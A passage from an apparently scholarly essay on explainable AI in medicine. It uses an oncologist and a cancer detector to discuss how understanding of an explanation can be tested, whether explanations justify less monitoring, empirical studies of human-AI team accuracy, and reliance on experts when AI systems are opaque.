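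Páez doesn't think people can get this ability just by changing inputs and watching the outputs. He calls the resulting generalisations weak, and thinks genuine what-if reasoning requires knowing how the model works. This seems too strict, since scientists learn a great deal about mechanisms by changing things and seeing what happens. But he is right that someone who has watched the engineer paste stamps onto fifty scans may have learned only about stamps. A good test therefore includes kinds of change that person hasn't seen.

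People can also have the ability without the feeling. Trout describes experiments in which people heard words spoken by various speakers over several days. Afterwards, they recognised words faster and with fewer errors when they heard them in one of those speakers' voices, although they didn't know they had learned anything about the voices. Similarly, an oncologist who, out of habit, predicts the detector's outputs well might still say she doesn't really understand it.

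An explanation can yield good predictions without being true. De Regt (2015) holds that understanding is the skill of using a theory to predict how a system behaves, and that the theory must be intelligible to its users but need not be true. On his view, the oncologist could understand the detector through a fictional model of it. That may be acceptable in physics, where scientists have explored the limits of their fictional models. For her purposes, though, a good score on the test can't replace the engineer's checks on whether his explanation is accurate.

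### A test for the oncologist

The obvious test is to ask her what the detector will output for some new scans, but she could do well on it without understanding anything. Suppose that she misses 12% of cancers, the detector misses 5%, and their mistakes are unrelated. If she just makes her own diagnosis and assumes the detector will agree, she will predict its output correctly for

0.88 × 0.95 + 0.12 × 0.05 ≈ 0.84,

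or 84%, of the scans that show cancer. That score reflects her knowledge of oncology and the detector's accuracy.

The engineer should choose scans for which her own diagnosis and his explanation lead to different predictions, such as harmless scars with ragged edges and real cancers whose margins he has smoothed. Suppose he prepares twelve and checks that the detector behaves on them as he claims. She will get nearly all of them wrong if she relies on her own diagnoses, and she has only about a 2% chance of getting ten or more right if she tosses a coin. He should also give her a similar set before the explanation, so that he can tell whether the explanation taught her anything.

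The oncologist should write down each prediction before she sees the output. Otherwise, she is likely to remember it as better than it was. Trout describes a study in which people estimated the chances of various outcomes of President Nixon's 1972 trip to China and the Soviet Union, such as a meeting with Mao. When asked to recall their estimates three to six months later, 84% showed hindsight bias, remembering their predictions as better than they had been. If the oncologist says she would have expected the detector to flag a scar only after seeing that it did, she hasn't shown that she understands the detector. Heck (2026), in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, recommends that scientists guard against the same mistake through preregistration, recording their predictions and methods before they collect data.

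Predictions are only part of the test. She should also be able to name conditions in which the detector fails, and say what would change her mind about it. If the engineer's explanation is that the detector responds to irregular margins and ignores marks left by the scanner, her answers might look like this:

| Task | Answer that suggests understanding | Answer that suggests only the feeling |
|---|---|---|
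| Predict the output for a harmless scar with a ragged edge | It will flag the scar, because it responds to the edge whatever caused it | It won't flag the scar, because the scar isn't cancer |
| Name a condition in which it fails | Cancers with smooth margins, or scans too blurred to show a margin | Difficult or unusual cases |
| Say what would change your mind | Pasting a stamp onto healthy scans makes it flag them | It starts making a lot of mistakes |

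The answers in the last column are sensible, but she could have given them without hearing the explanation, and two of them are true of nearly any detector. The last one would also be slow to protect her patients, because a missed tumour may not come to light for months.

The engineer can also ask her how sure she is of each prediction. If she is 90% sure on average but gets only six out of twelve right, she has the feeling without the understanding. Telling her so may help. Trout mentions a 1987 study in which a rigorous course of feedback eliminated overconfidence. He draws little hope from it because scientists don't normally get that kind of feedback. But a hospital could easily provide some before it introduces a new detector.

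Researchers can use similar tests to compare types of explanation. In a 2011 study that Páez cites, Huysmans and colleagues gave 51 business students credit-scoring problems with the rules presented in different formats. The students answered more accurately, quickly and confidently with decision tables than with decision trees or written rules. But the rules were extremely simple, so this doesn't show that confidence and performance would also go together for explanations of a large neural network.

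### Believing a good explanation for a bad reason

The oncologist could pass the whole test and still hold her belief on poor grounds. Suppose the engineer's company sends her a forty-page report. The explanation in it is accurate, she understands it, and together with what she knows about tumours it is a good reason to believe that the detector works for her patients. But she is convinced instead by the elegant diagrams and confident prose, because she thinks that people who produce such a document must know what they are doing. She would have believed a report with the same diagrams and prose even if its explanation were worthless.

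She has good grounds for her belief but doesn't hold it justifiably, like the oncologist who had read a sound study but believed the salesman because of his old school. Internalists and reliabilists can agree about this, the former because her good reasons play no part in why she holds the belief, and the latter because judging software by the look of its documentation is not a reliable way to find out whether it works.

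A polished report supports the belief that a system works properly only to the extent that good systems are more likely than bad ones to come with such a report. Polish might be slightly reliable evidence if careful companies tended to write better reports, but it is much weaker evidence now that anyone can ask a language model to write a fluent report about a bad detector.

Asking her why she believes the detector works may not reveal the problem, because she will sincerely cite the explanation. A better check is to show her an equally polished report on a second detector, with similar test results but an explanation showing that it relies on the training hospital's stamp. If she expects the second detector to work just as well at her clinic, the content of the reports isn't affecting her judgment. If she trusts it much less, she is at least using what she reads. The diagrams may still have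 impressed her, but that does no harm if the explanation would be enough to support her belief without them.

### When the explanation doesn't get through

The oncologist may still fail the test after the engineer has explained the detector as well as he can. Truong, Puranam and Tsetlin (2025), in *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable*, use a mathematical model to argue that this can happen even if both people are rational, honest and motivated, communicate perfectly, and share some knowledge.

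In their model, the explainer knows a number of concepts, N, and shares some of them, K, with the other person. To explain a new concept, he has to find a shared one and connect the new concept to it. He doesn't know which concepts they share, so he tries them one at a time. In the most favourable case, where all his concepts connect directly to one another, the average number of attempts he needs is

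N / (K + 1).

With 300 concepts, of which they share 10, he needs about 27 attempts. If they share only two, he needs 100.

Each attempt takes time, so it can be rational to give up. Suppose the engineer has 300 concepts and considers every amount of overlap equally likely. His first attempt has a 1/2 chance of success. If it fails, he should suspect that they share fewer concepts than he thought, and the chance falls to 1/3 for the second attempt, 1/4 for the third, and so on. (Truong and colleagues give a figure slightly lower than 1/3, apparently because of an algebra error.) If the time each attempt takes is worth a twentieth as much as a successful explanation, he should stop after 19 failures. At that point there is still a 93% probability that they share at least one concept he hasn't tried.

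The central claim is correct that shared knowledge doesn't guarantee a successful explanation, but "inevitable" is too strong. In this example, the engineer would succeed before giving up 95% of the time. The prospects are poor only if the two people share very little. If he knew that they shared just 10 of his 300 concepts, the 27 attempts would take more effort than the explanation was worth, so he shouldn't start.

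The model is too pessimistic in one way, because the engineer in it chooses his concepts almost at random. A real engineer would know he is talking to an oncologist, so he could begin with tumours and scans. He could also ask her what she knows about statistics, and use that one answer to include or rule out dozens of concepts.

In other ways, the model makes understanding too easy. A single shared concept is enough for success, and the learner accepts any chain of reasoning from it, however long. The learner fails only because time runs out, whereas real people also lose track of long arguments. Truong and colleagues have therefore not shown that some things are too hard for some people to understand. Páez complained that researchers had neglected how long users need to understand an explanation, and said that nobody should expect a doctor to acquire a computer scientist's expertise.

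The most important thing the model leaves out is that both people can be wrong about whether an explanation has succeeded. Truong and colleagues give the example of an engineer who has to explain a random forest, a model that combines the outputs of many decision trees, to a doctor. They suggest that he would do better to start from her habit of seeking second opinions than from the mathematics, but that he might not realise this in the time available. If he did, the doctor might well feel that she understood. But the trees in a random forest all learn from samples of the same data, so if the scans in that data carry a misleading stamp, most of the trees may rely on it. They are more like colleagues who trained together at one hospital than like independent experts. If the doctor stops asking questions once the comparison makes sense to her, the explanation will have failed without either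 of them knowing.

Truong and colleagues also warn that a language model could win people's trust with facile explanations, after which people would demand fewer explanations from it. They recommend that developers build verifiable track records for their systems, because that is why people trust calculators. Their "trust" is then close to the justified reliance on test results that a good trial allows, and the oncologist may have more than faith to rely on even if an explanation fails.

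If her predictions on fresh sets of altered scans stop improving after a few sessions, the engineer could stop trying to explain the whole network and instead help her test one belief that matters to her, such as that the stamp in the corner makes no difference. She can paste stamps onto scans from her own clinic, write down what she expects, and see whether the score changes. She won't understand how the detector finds tumours, and shouldn't claim to, but she will have a good reason of her own for believing one thing about it.

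## Deciding whether an explanation permits less checking

Suppose the engineer has tested the explanation, and the oncologist can predict what the detector will do with altered scans and knows from the trial how often it is right. She still reads every scan herself before she accepts the detector's output. This takes most of her day, and she wants to know whether she can now check less.

Ferrario and Loi think the explanation gives the doctor no reason to check the system less. In their view, consulting explanations is a way of checking the system, so it can't also be a reason to stop checking. But they think explanations could give her patients a reason to trust her diagnoses.

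### Trust as reliance with little monitoring

Monitoring a system means checking its outputs while relying on it. The oncologist can do this by reading the scan herself, asking a colleague or looking at a heat map. Ferrario and Loi treat trust as the opposite of monitoring, so the less she monitors a detector she relies on, the more she trusts it. They distinguish three forms of trust:

- Simple trust is relying on a system with little monitoring, without any belief about whether it is trustworthy.
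- Reflective trust is just the belief that it is trustworthy, however much the person monitors it.
- Paradigmatic trust is relying on it with little monitoring because of that belief.

They say that explanations foster trust only if they produce paradigmatic trust, and only if the belief behind it is both justified and warranted. The idea of warranted trust comes from Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*. They call trust warranted if the system's trustworthiness causes it. (Both papers use "trustworthiness" for what the system can actually do, without Kästner and colleagues' condition about the stakeholder.)

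For example, a user might trust a model because it has a well-designed interface. Companies with large budgets tend to produce both good interfaces and good models, so this user will often be right. But if someone damaged the model but not the interface, the user would trust the model as much as before, so the trust is unwarranted. Jacovi and colleagues suggest testing for this by measuring people's trust, making the model better or worse, and measuring their trust again.

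A belief can be justified without being warranted. On an internalist view, a convincing but fraudulent study could justify the oncologist's belief in a detector that happens to work, but she would have held that belief even if the detector missed every tumour. Warranted trust can also be excessive, as Ferrario and Loi point out, because the definition requires trust to vary with the system's quality but not by any particular amount. Someone who checks 1% of outputs when a detector is right 95% of the time, and 2% when it is right 60% of the time, trusts the bad detector far too much, even though that trust is warranted.

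Ferrario and Loi describe four types of physician, depending on what they believe about an AI system and how much they monitor it:

| | Little monitoring | Much monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| **Justified and warranted belief that the AI is trustworthy** | The trained physician has used it many times, knows its patterns of error and has discussed its internal logic with the engineers | The careful physician thinks it is useful, but only if someone supervises it to catch obvious errors |
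| **No such belief** | The naive enthusiast relies on casual recommendations from colleagues or on how easy it is to use | The sceptic started the job a few days ago and has never used it |

Only the trained physician has the kind of trust that explanations are supposed to foster. The enthusiast behaves the same way, so a hospital couldn't tell the two apart by counting how often they check.

### Why Ferrario and Loi think explanations mean more checking

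To foster this kind of trust, an explanation would have to give the oncologist evidence that the detector is reliable, and that evidence would have to make it reasonable for her to monitor the detector less. Ferrario and Loi don't find either step plausible. People can test an AI system to find out how often it is right, without any explanation. An explanation can help a user decide whether a suspicious output is a mistake, but a user who does this is still monitoring the system.

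Their example is an experienced dermatologist who disagrees with an AI system about whether a skin lesion is cancer. He hesitates to overrule it because it is, on average, more accurate than doctors with his experience. Then a heat map shows him that the pixels that mattered most are far from the lesion, so he decides to follow his own judgment. The AI system is no more reliable, and he has monitored it more, but he may have saved the patient from a wrong diagnosis.

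The patient relies on the AI system and the dermatologist together (the AI-user dyad). If explanations help users catch errors, they make the dyad more reliable and give the patient a better reason to trust it. Ferrario and Loi conclude that explanations can support the public's trust in the dyad but not the user's trust in the AI. This resolves what they call an apparent paradox, that the public can trust AI only if it can trust at least some users not to trust the AI fully.

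*Attitudinal Tensions in the Joint Pursuit of Explainable and Trusted AI* argues that explanations are useful only to someone who thinks critically about them, whereas trusting a system involves putting questions about its reliability out of mind. A hospital that wants its oncologists both to trust the detector and to scrutinise its explanations is therefore asking for incompatible attitudes. One solution the article suggests is for some people to trust the system and others to scrutinise its explanations, as the patient and the dermatologist do.

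Ferrario and Loi concede that if the engineer uses explanations to find a fault and then fixes it, the detector becomes more reliable, and the oncologist may have good reason to monitor it less. But they regard the explanations' contribution as indirect and inessential, because the engineer can test the detector once it is fixed, and how he found the fault is irrelevant to the oncologist. They also consider a patient who would trust an AI system more after hearing that its developers had examined it with explanation methods. They reply similarly that it is unjustified to treat an explainable model with limited testing as more reliable than an unexplainable one that has succeeded in many more, and more diverse, cases.

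### Where the argument goes too far

I think Ferrario and Loi are right about the dermatologist's heat map. A local explanation of one output is little evidence about the system's other outputs, and examining it takes time. But their conclusion covers explanations in general, and it seems too strong for some of them.

Explanations can be useful evidence of reliability even if, as Ferrario and Loi argue, they are not necessary for assessing it. In the example with two hospitals, an informative explanation raised the classifier's expected accuracy from 84.5% to 92% at hospital B, where nobody had tested it. The explanation gave evidence about the classifier itself, not about how someone uses it. Ferrario and Loi can fairly reply that a test at B would be better, but sometimes nobody can run one. A test can also miss a fault. The pneumonia model that rated asthma as protective would have passed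 at any hospital that treated asthma patients as urgently as those in its training data.

Their own description of the trained physician also counts against them. They consider his low level of monitoring justified, partly because he discussed the system's internal logic in depth with its engineers. It is hard to see what he got from these discussions if not an explanation.

An explanation can also help a user check fewer outputs by suggesting which ones to check. Jacovi and colleagues imagine a model that is right only 50% of the time on a yes-or-no task. From an explanation, the user learns that the model is more likely to be right about some types of case than others. Suppose it is right about 90% of scans from an old machine and 10% of scans from a new one, with equal numbers of each. A user who knows this can accept its outputs for the old machine with much more confidence than its average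 accuracy would justify.

Ferrario and Loi object that knowing when a model is right improves how people use the model but doesn't make it more accurate. This is true of its average accuracy. But the belief that the model works on scans from the old machine is still a belief about the model, and it can justify less monitoring of its outputs on those scans.

A more realistic case is a detector that is wrong about 50 scans in 1,000. The engineer has explained that it responds to irregular margins, so the oncologist suspects that it does badly on the 200 scans where the margin is smooth or blurred. She tests this on old scans with known diagnoses and finds that 35 of the 50 errors are among those 200. She would have to check 700 scans chosen at random to include as many errors. The 800 scans with other margins contain 15 errors, a rate of about 1.9%. If that is acceptable, she can stop checking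 four-fifths of the outputs.

Most of the engineer's justification comes from the test, as Ferrario and Loi would no doubt say. But without the explanation, she probably wouldn't have thought to divide the scans by their margins. Her case also doesn't fit Ferrario and Loi's description of debugging, because she hasn't changed the detector. She has a good reason to rely on it with less monitoring.

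### How a user can make the pair worse

For the outputs she does check, the oncologist improves on the detector only if she overturns enough errors without overturning too many correct outputs. Suppose an AI system answers yes or no in 1,000 cases and is right in 850. Overturning an error always produces the right answer, because there are only two answers, and overturning a correct output always produces the wrong one. So the number of right answers is

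850 + errors overturned − correct outputs overturned.

| What the user does | Right answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts every output | 850 | 85% |
| Overturns 60 of the 150 errors and 34 correct outputs | 850 + 60 − 34 = 876 | 87.6% |
| Overturns 60 of the 150 errors and 85 correct outputs | 850 + 60 − 85 = 825 | 82.5% |

Both users who overturn outputs catch 40% of the errors, but one overturns 4% of the correct outputs and the other 10%. A user who remembers mainly the errors she caught could easily believe that she is helping when she isn't.

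The better the AI system is, the harder it is to improve on. If it is right with probability p, a user raises its accuracy only if

share of errors overturned / share of correct outputs overturned > p / (1 − p).

To avoid lowering accuracy, a user must be at least about 5.7 times as likely to overturn an error as a correct output when the system is 85% accurate, and at least 19 times as likely when it is 95% accurate. The user who raised accuracy from 85% to 87.6% would lower it from 95% to 93.2% on a more accurate system if she overturned the same shares of errors and correct outputs.

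But the kind of error matters as well as accuracy. If the 60 errors were missed cancers and the 85 correct outputs were all-clears for healthy patients, many hospitals would accept 85 unnecessary biopsies to find 60 more cancers. The oncologist should therefore count the two kinds of correction separately and decide how much each matters.

### Experiments on catching errors

Whether explanations help people identify which outputs to overturn is an empirical question, as Ferrario and Loi acknowledge. Many studies seem to show that explanations improve people's decisions. But in those that Bansal, Wu and colleagues reviewed in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), the AI system alone performed much better than people alone, and better than people with its help. In one study of fake hotel reviews, for example, people were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with the AI system's help, while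 the system alone was right 87% of the time. When the system is this much better, people can improve by accepting more of its outputs, without getting any better at spotting its errors.

Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI system were about equally good. They recruited 1,626 people online to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer questions from a law school admission test, and ended up with about 100 in each condition. Some worked alone, some saw the system's answer and how confident it was, and others also saw an explanation. The explanation highlighted influential words or a phrase in the reviews, and for the law questions it was a short argument written by a person. Participants judging reviews could earn a bonus for being right more than 90% of the time, so they couldn't get it by copying the system, which was right 84% of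 the time.

On the beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time alone, 89% when they saw the system's answer and confidence, and 88% when the most basic type of explanation was added. People working with the system did better than either did alone on all three tasks, but adding explanations never helped significantly more than showing the system's confidence. Explanations written by people didn't help significantly either, so the quality of the automatic explanations can't be the only reason.

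In general, explanations made people more likely to accept the system's answer whether it was right or wrong. This can leave accuracy unchanged. If an explanation persuades the user who overturned 60 errors and 34 correct outputs to overturn 15 fewer of each, she and the system still get 850 + 45 − 19 = 876 answers right, but she catches 15 fewer errors.

The book reviews were an exception. When the system was wrong about them, the basic explanation raised accuracy by 5% compared with showing confidence alone. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could spot these errors unaided and so learned to rely on the system less. Participants also found out after every review whether they were right, whereas an oncologist usually doesn't find out after an all-clear.

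### Clinicians and biased AI

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether explanations protect clinicians from a biased system. According to The Hospitalist, the participants were hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 states. The researchers randomly assigned 226 of them to AI predictions with explanations and 231 to predictions without. The explanations were heat maps on chest X-rays. Each participant judged whether the patients in nine written cases of acute respiratory failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Some predictions came from deliberately biased models, such as one that tended to diagnose pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over.

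Without AI, the clinicians' diagnoses were right 73% of the time. These are the changes from that baseline, in percentage points:

| | Prediction only | Prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard AI | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased AI | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The explanations recovered only about two of the 11 points lost to the biased AI, and the difference was not statistically significant. Jabbour and colleagues conclude that explanations did not reduce the harm. The study was probably too small to rule out a modest benefit, but it gives little support to the hope that doctors will behave like Ferrario and Loi's dermatologist, who noticed that the map highlighted the wrong place and drew the right conclusion. Most of the clinicians in the study either didn't notice the wrong highlighting or didn't change their minds.

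Other medical experiments provide little evidence that explanations help. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with AI predictions, and 88.5% with predictions and heat maps. The last increase was not statistically significant. The neurosurgeons worked through the conditions in that order, so even a real improvement at the end might have come from looking at the scans again.

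*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* reports a study in which 86 intensive-care doctors chose doses of two drugs for a series of patients. AI suggestions strongly influenced the doses, but adding simple explanations did not increase that influence. The doctors' ratings of how useful the explanations were had no relation to whether the explanations affected their prescriptions, which is another reason not to judge explanations by questionnaires.

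*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a more favourable result, but the AI system's advice in that study was always correct. Anything that made people follow the advice more often, even an explanation with no content, would have improved their accuracy. The study therefore can't show whether explanations help people catch errors.

### When people use explanations to check

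These results may arise because checking an explanation often takes as much effort as solving the problem. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022) argue that people weigh the effort of engaging with an explanation against the benefits. They tested this in five studies with 731 participants, who had to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI system that was sometimes wrong. In easy mazes, where people could check the answer without an explanation, explanations made no difference to overreliance (accepting the system's wrong answers). In hard mazes, people who saw an explanation accepted fewer wrong answers than people who saw only the answer. Overreliance also depended on how difficult the explanation was and how much money people could earn.

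A route drawn through a maze is an unusually good explanation for reducing checking, because anyone can follow it and see whether it crosses a wall, which would make the answer wrong. A heat map on a tumour helps less, because the oncologist still has to decide whether the tumour is malignant. She would get more help from something she could verify quickly, such as last year's scan beside this year's with the lesion's growth marked, even if the detector hadn't used that comparison to reach its output.

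### The average over many experiments

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI performed 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the person or the AI system alone, whichever was better. Whether the system provided explanations made no significant difference to either comparison.

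It mattered much more who was better to begin with. When people were better than the AI system, the pair outperformed both of them, by 0.46 on average. When the AI system was better, the pair did worse than the system by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with tasks from one research team, which used the same experimental design for each:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
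| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

These experiments suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to overrule the AI system. If so, the oncologist is at a disadvantage, since she misses 12% of cancers and the detector misses 5%. The average result may not hold in her clinic, and most participants were not specialists with years of training. But she shouldn't assume that her checks improve on the detector's results just because she is an expert.

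The same researchers have since built a system in which AI agents find and analyse new studies. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers 420 papers about generative AI, which includes language models. The overall pattern is the same. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53, but worse by 0.35 than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

This time, people gained more from AI, compared with working alone, in experiments where it provided an explanation (p = 0.002). The researchers describe this analysis as exploratory and warn that it doesn't establish causes, since experiments with explanations may differ from the others in many ways. They also checked only 30 papers themselves at each stage of the automated process.

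Even if explanations caused the gain in accuracy, people may not have caught more of the AI system's errors. Suppose the system is right 85% of the time and people working alone are right 70% of the time. An explanation that persuades people to accept nearly all of the system's answers will bring their accuracy close to 85%, but they will also accept nearly all of its errors.

An experiment that Sunnie Kim and colleagues reported in 2025 suggests that this could be part of what happens. When 308 people answered factual questions with a language model's help, explanations made them rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. They relied less on incorrect answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contained inconsistencies. As with the maze, people seem to do better with something they can check. A newer model's explanations may contain fewer inconsistencies for people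 to notice, even when its answers are wrong.

### Testing the oncologist and the detector together

These experiments weaken Ferrario and Loi's suggestion that patients can treat explainability as a proxy for a dyad's reliability, though they don't refute the claim that explanations can make a dyad more reliable. Ferrario and Loi propose the proxy because data on how well a particular doctor works with a particular AI system are scarce, and hospitals are unlikely to share them with patients. But if adding explanations usually makes little difference to how many errors people catch, a patient who learns that the detector comes with heat maps has learned very little about whether to trust the diagnosis.

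It would be better to measure the pair directly. In their later work, Ferrario and colleagues hold that a patient, manager or regulator is justified in accepting a human-AI team's output if the team's way of working is reliable. They add that researchers should look for efficient gains, because a design that requires sustained monitoring or long deliberation may only shift the burden to the user. If the oncologist spends an extra three minutes on each of sixty scans a day, she has three fewer hours for other work.

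The hospital could give her 400 old scans with known diagnoses, including 80 on which the detector was wrong. She would see half the scans with explanations and half without, and the hospital would record how many errors and how many correct outputs she overturned, and how long she took. The detector is wrong more often in this test than in the clinic, so the hospital should use the formula to calculate the effect of her corrections at the detector's normal accuracy. The result is probably optimistic, because she may be more alert in a test full of mistakes than in her ordinary work.

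The hospital could also try Jacovi and colleagues' test of warranted trust by secretly replacing the detector with a worse version for some of the old scans. If she accepts the worse version's outputs just as readily, her trust doesn't depend on how well the detector works, no matter what she has understood about it.

Such a test might show that she can check less, even if the explanations don't help her. Suppose on scans with clear, irregular margins she overturns two correct outputs for every wrong one, and the errors she catches are no more serious than the ones she introduces. Her patients would then be better off if she accepted the detector's output on those scans and spent the time on the blurred ones.

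## Relying on experts who understand the system

Few oncologists have the time to predict a detector's outputs on altered scans, or the training to ask how often an explanation method misses planted faults. Suppose our oncologist has neither, but the engineer has done this work and tells her that the detector ignores the hospital's stamp and will work properly for her patients. She believes him. If his understanding justifies his own belief, it may also justify hers.

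### Reasons at second hand

The philosopher John Hardwig argued in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) that relying on experts can justify a belief. If you have good reasons to believe that someone else has good reasons to believe a claim, he thought, then you have good reasons to believe it too, even if you could never understand those reasons yourself. One of his examples was a physics paper with 99 authors. None of them could have done the whole experiment alone, and some would not have known how the group arrived at the published figure. If a justified belief required having all the evidence yourself, none of the 99 would have been justified in believing their own result. In later work, which Koskinen quotes, Hardwig called the trustworthiness of a community's members "the ultimate foundation for much of our knowledge".

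The oncologist's reasons are then reasons about the engineer, which an internalist can accept, but she needs quite a lot of them:

- The engineer understands the detector well enough to know whether it works properly for her patients.
- He tells her what he really believes, including what he is unsure about.
- Other people could find out if he were careless or dishonest.
- She has evidence for all of this.

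The first condition requires the engineer to know some oncology as well as how the detector works. On the third, Koskinen points out that scientists don't trust one another blindly. They document their work so that other experts can check it later. The engineer could keep his test scans, his code and a record of every test that went badly. The oncologist might never look at any of it, but he would know that another engineer could check it.

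### Choosing between experts

Suppose an engineer from a rival company tells her that the detector does rely on the stamp. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), Goldman asked how a layperson can choose between experts who disagree. He considered five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, whether other experts agree with them, how people who assess expertise rate them (including through formal qualifications), their interests and biases, and their track records.

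The arguments are of limited use to the oncologist because she can't assess most of the technical premises. She may notice that one engineer answers every objection while the other changes the subject. This is some evidence that the first engineer is right, but people who are wrong can also win debates by speaking well.

A track record is more promising, because people can often check a prediction that they couldn't have made themselves. In Goldman's example, most of us can't work out when the next eclipse will happen, but we can see whether it happens on the predicted day. Similarly, the engineer could predict which of her clinic's old scans the detector will get wrong, and she could check his predictions against the biopsies without knowing how he made them.

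Interests matter because they change how often an expert approves something bad. Suppose an impartial engineer's approval is as informative as the explanation method in the example with two hospitals, so it raises the probability that the detector ignores the stamp from 70% to 91%. If the engineer's employer wants the sale, he might still approve 90% of good detectors but 60% of bad ones instead of 20%. His approval then raises the probability only to

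0.7 × 0.9 / (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.6) ≈ 0.78.

The agreement of other experts is valuable if they reached their conclusions independently. If a second impartial engineer also approves the detector after examining it, and his mistakes are unrelated to the first one's, the probability rises from 91% to about 98%. But if he reads the first report and would have agreed with whatever it contained, the probability stays at 91%. Goldman made this point about gurus. Even thousands of followers add no evidence if they would all have repeated whatever the guru said. If the two engineers use the same heat-map method, the probability is somewhere between 91% and 98%.

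### An explanation or a verdict

The engineer can give the oncologist his verdict, "It works properly for your patients", or an explanation, such as "It responds to irregular margins, and the stamp makes no difference". The oncologist takes the engineer's word either way, but the two statements justify different beliefs.

When an expert tells a clinician that a cancer detector works properly, his verdict justifies her in believing that it does, but in believing very little else. If her clinic buys a new scanner, she has to ask him again. She also depends on his standard, because he may think that a detector that misses one cancer in ten is working properly.

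The engineer's explanation gives her second-hand justification for a belief about how the detector works. She can combine this with what she knows about tumours and conclude that the detector will probably miss cancers with smooth margins, which the engineer may not have realised. If it keeps missing tumours with very irregular margins, she might also realise that either the engineer was wrong or something has changed.

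She gets these benefits only if she understands his explanation. If she would misapply it, a verdict with clear limits is safer. He could tell her that the detector misses at most 7% of cancers on her current scanner, that she shouldn't rely on it when the margins are smooth, and that none of this holds once he retrains it. She could use that advice without understanding the reasons for it, although he needed to understand the detector to give it.

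### When nobody understands the system

Even engineers don't fully understand large neural networks. Koskinen thinks this breaks an arrangement that science depends on. Scientists constantly use instruments they don't understand, and on the view she defends, this is acceptable as long as somebody understands the instrument, takes responsibility for it and deserves trust. She means trust in the richer sense, which only people can betray, for example by faking a calibration.

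Koskinen uses Paul Humphreys's idea of essential opacity to argue that, for many AI systems, the chain of trust doesn't end with anyone who can fully answer for the system. A process is essentially opaque to someone if their nature makes it impossible for them to know everything relevant to whether they should believe its results. A microscope is opaque to a biologist who never studied optics, but not essentially opaque, because she could learn optics. If no human could know all the relevant facts about a network, its developers can't fully answer for it either. As an example of what may go unnoticed in such systems, Koskinen describes a small, colourful printed patch that made image classifiers label almost any scene as a toaster. Its designers did not entirely know why it worked.

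Koskinen also considers whether a scientist and an AI system might form a single agent, with the scientist taking responsibility for both. Some philosophers who accept such extended agents require the human to be able to monitor the instrument, which seems impossible if it is essentially opaque. Andy Clark doesn't require this. But then the scientist takes responsibility for something she can't oversee, and Koskinen doesn't think that is compatible with the kind of trust science needs.

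Ortmann (2025), in *Of opaque oracles*, replies with the example of AlphaFold2, a neural network that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids. Nobody can fully explain how it does this. In 2020 it took part in CASP, a contest to predict protein shapes that laboratories have measured but not yet published. Its median error in the position of a protein's backbone was about one ångström, which is less than the width of a carbon atom. The next best method's error was nearly three times as large. Ortmann concludes that relying on an opaque system requires reliability, not trust in the system. Researchers must have compellingly established that it is reliable in a given context, and we must be able to trust those researchers.

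The last part of that condition partly supports Koskinen, because Ortmann's chain still depends on trust. Ortmann only changes what the people at the end of it have to understand. The organisers of CASP need to know that the measured shapes stayed secret and that they calculated the errors correctly, and they can vouch for both without knowing how AlphaFold2 works. The oncologist's chain could similarly end with the people who ran the trial.

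AlphaFold2 is a favourable case, though, because it gives a confidence score for each part of a structure, and a biologist who needs to be sure can measure the protein. Missed tumours are much harder to notice. In the pneumonia project, the crucial test would have required withholding intensive care from patients with asthma. That would have been unethical, so there was no such test for an evaluator to vouch for. Koskinen's worry is much more serious in cases like this, because people have neither an adequate test nor anyone who understands the system.

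Peters (2024), in *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem*, objects to the idea that taking full responsibility for a system requires fully understanding it. This seems right. A hospital is responsible for the drugs it gives, even those like paracetamol whose mechanism isn't fully understood. And if a company could disown its product because nobody understood it, the company would have a reason to avoid understanding it.

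Zakharova goes further, arguing that the principles AlphaFold uses can count as scientific knowledge even though they are opaque to humans, if they are properly integrated into the collective work of science. On her view, the scientific community can know something that no individual scientist knows. This may be true, but it doesn't help the oncologist, who needs her own reason to rely on that knowledge.

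### Certificates

In *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, Schmidt and Blatt (2026) accept that a reliable system doesn't always need an explanation. But they criticise computational reliabilism for treating reliability as a property of the software alone, because the process that produces a belief also includes what the person does with the output.

Their example is KIARA, a German project to develop a robot that police could send into a suspected bomb laboratory. If the robot's screen shows "door, 100%", an inexperienced officer may conclude that there is certainly a door, while someone who knows the system's limits will be more cautious. The robot also maps radiation, but its designers made the map for radiation from solid objects, so an officer who doesn't know this could misread the map of a contaminated laboratory. Whether an output is part of a reliable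 process can therefore depend on who reads it.

Schmidt and Blatt also think that the required reliability rises with the stakes. Suppose you remember that your bank opens on Saturdays, so you skip Friday's queue. If the worst outcome is a small fine, you may know that the bank will be open, but perhaps you don't if a mistake would be disastrous. Philosophers call this effect of stakes on knowledge pragmatic encroachment, and disagree about whether it is real. *The Epistemic Cost of Opacity* similarly concludes that using opaque AI undermines doctors' knowledge in high-stakes contexts. A doctor who lacks knowledge for this reason might still have a justified belief, since knowledge usually requires more than justified belief.

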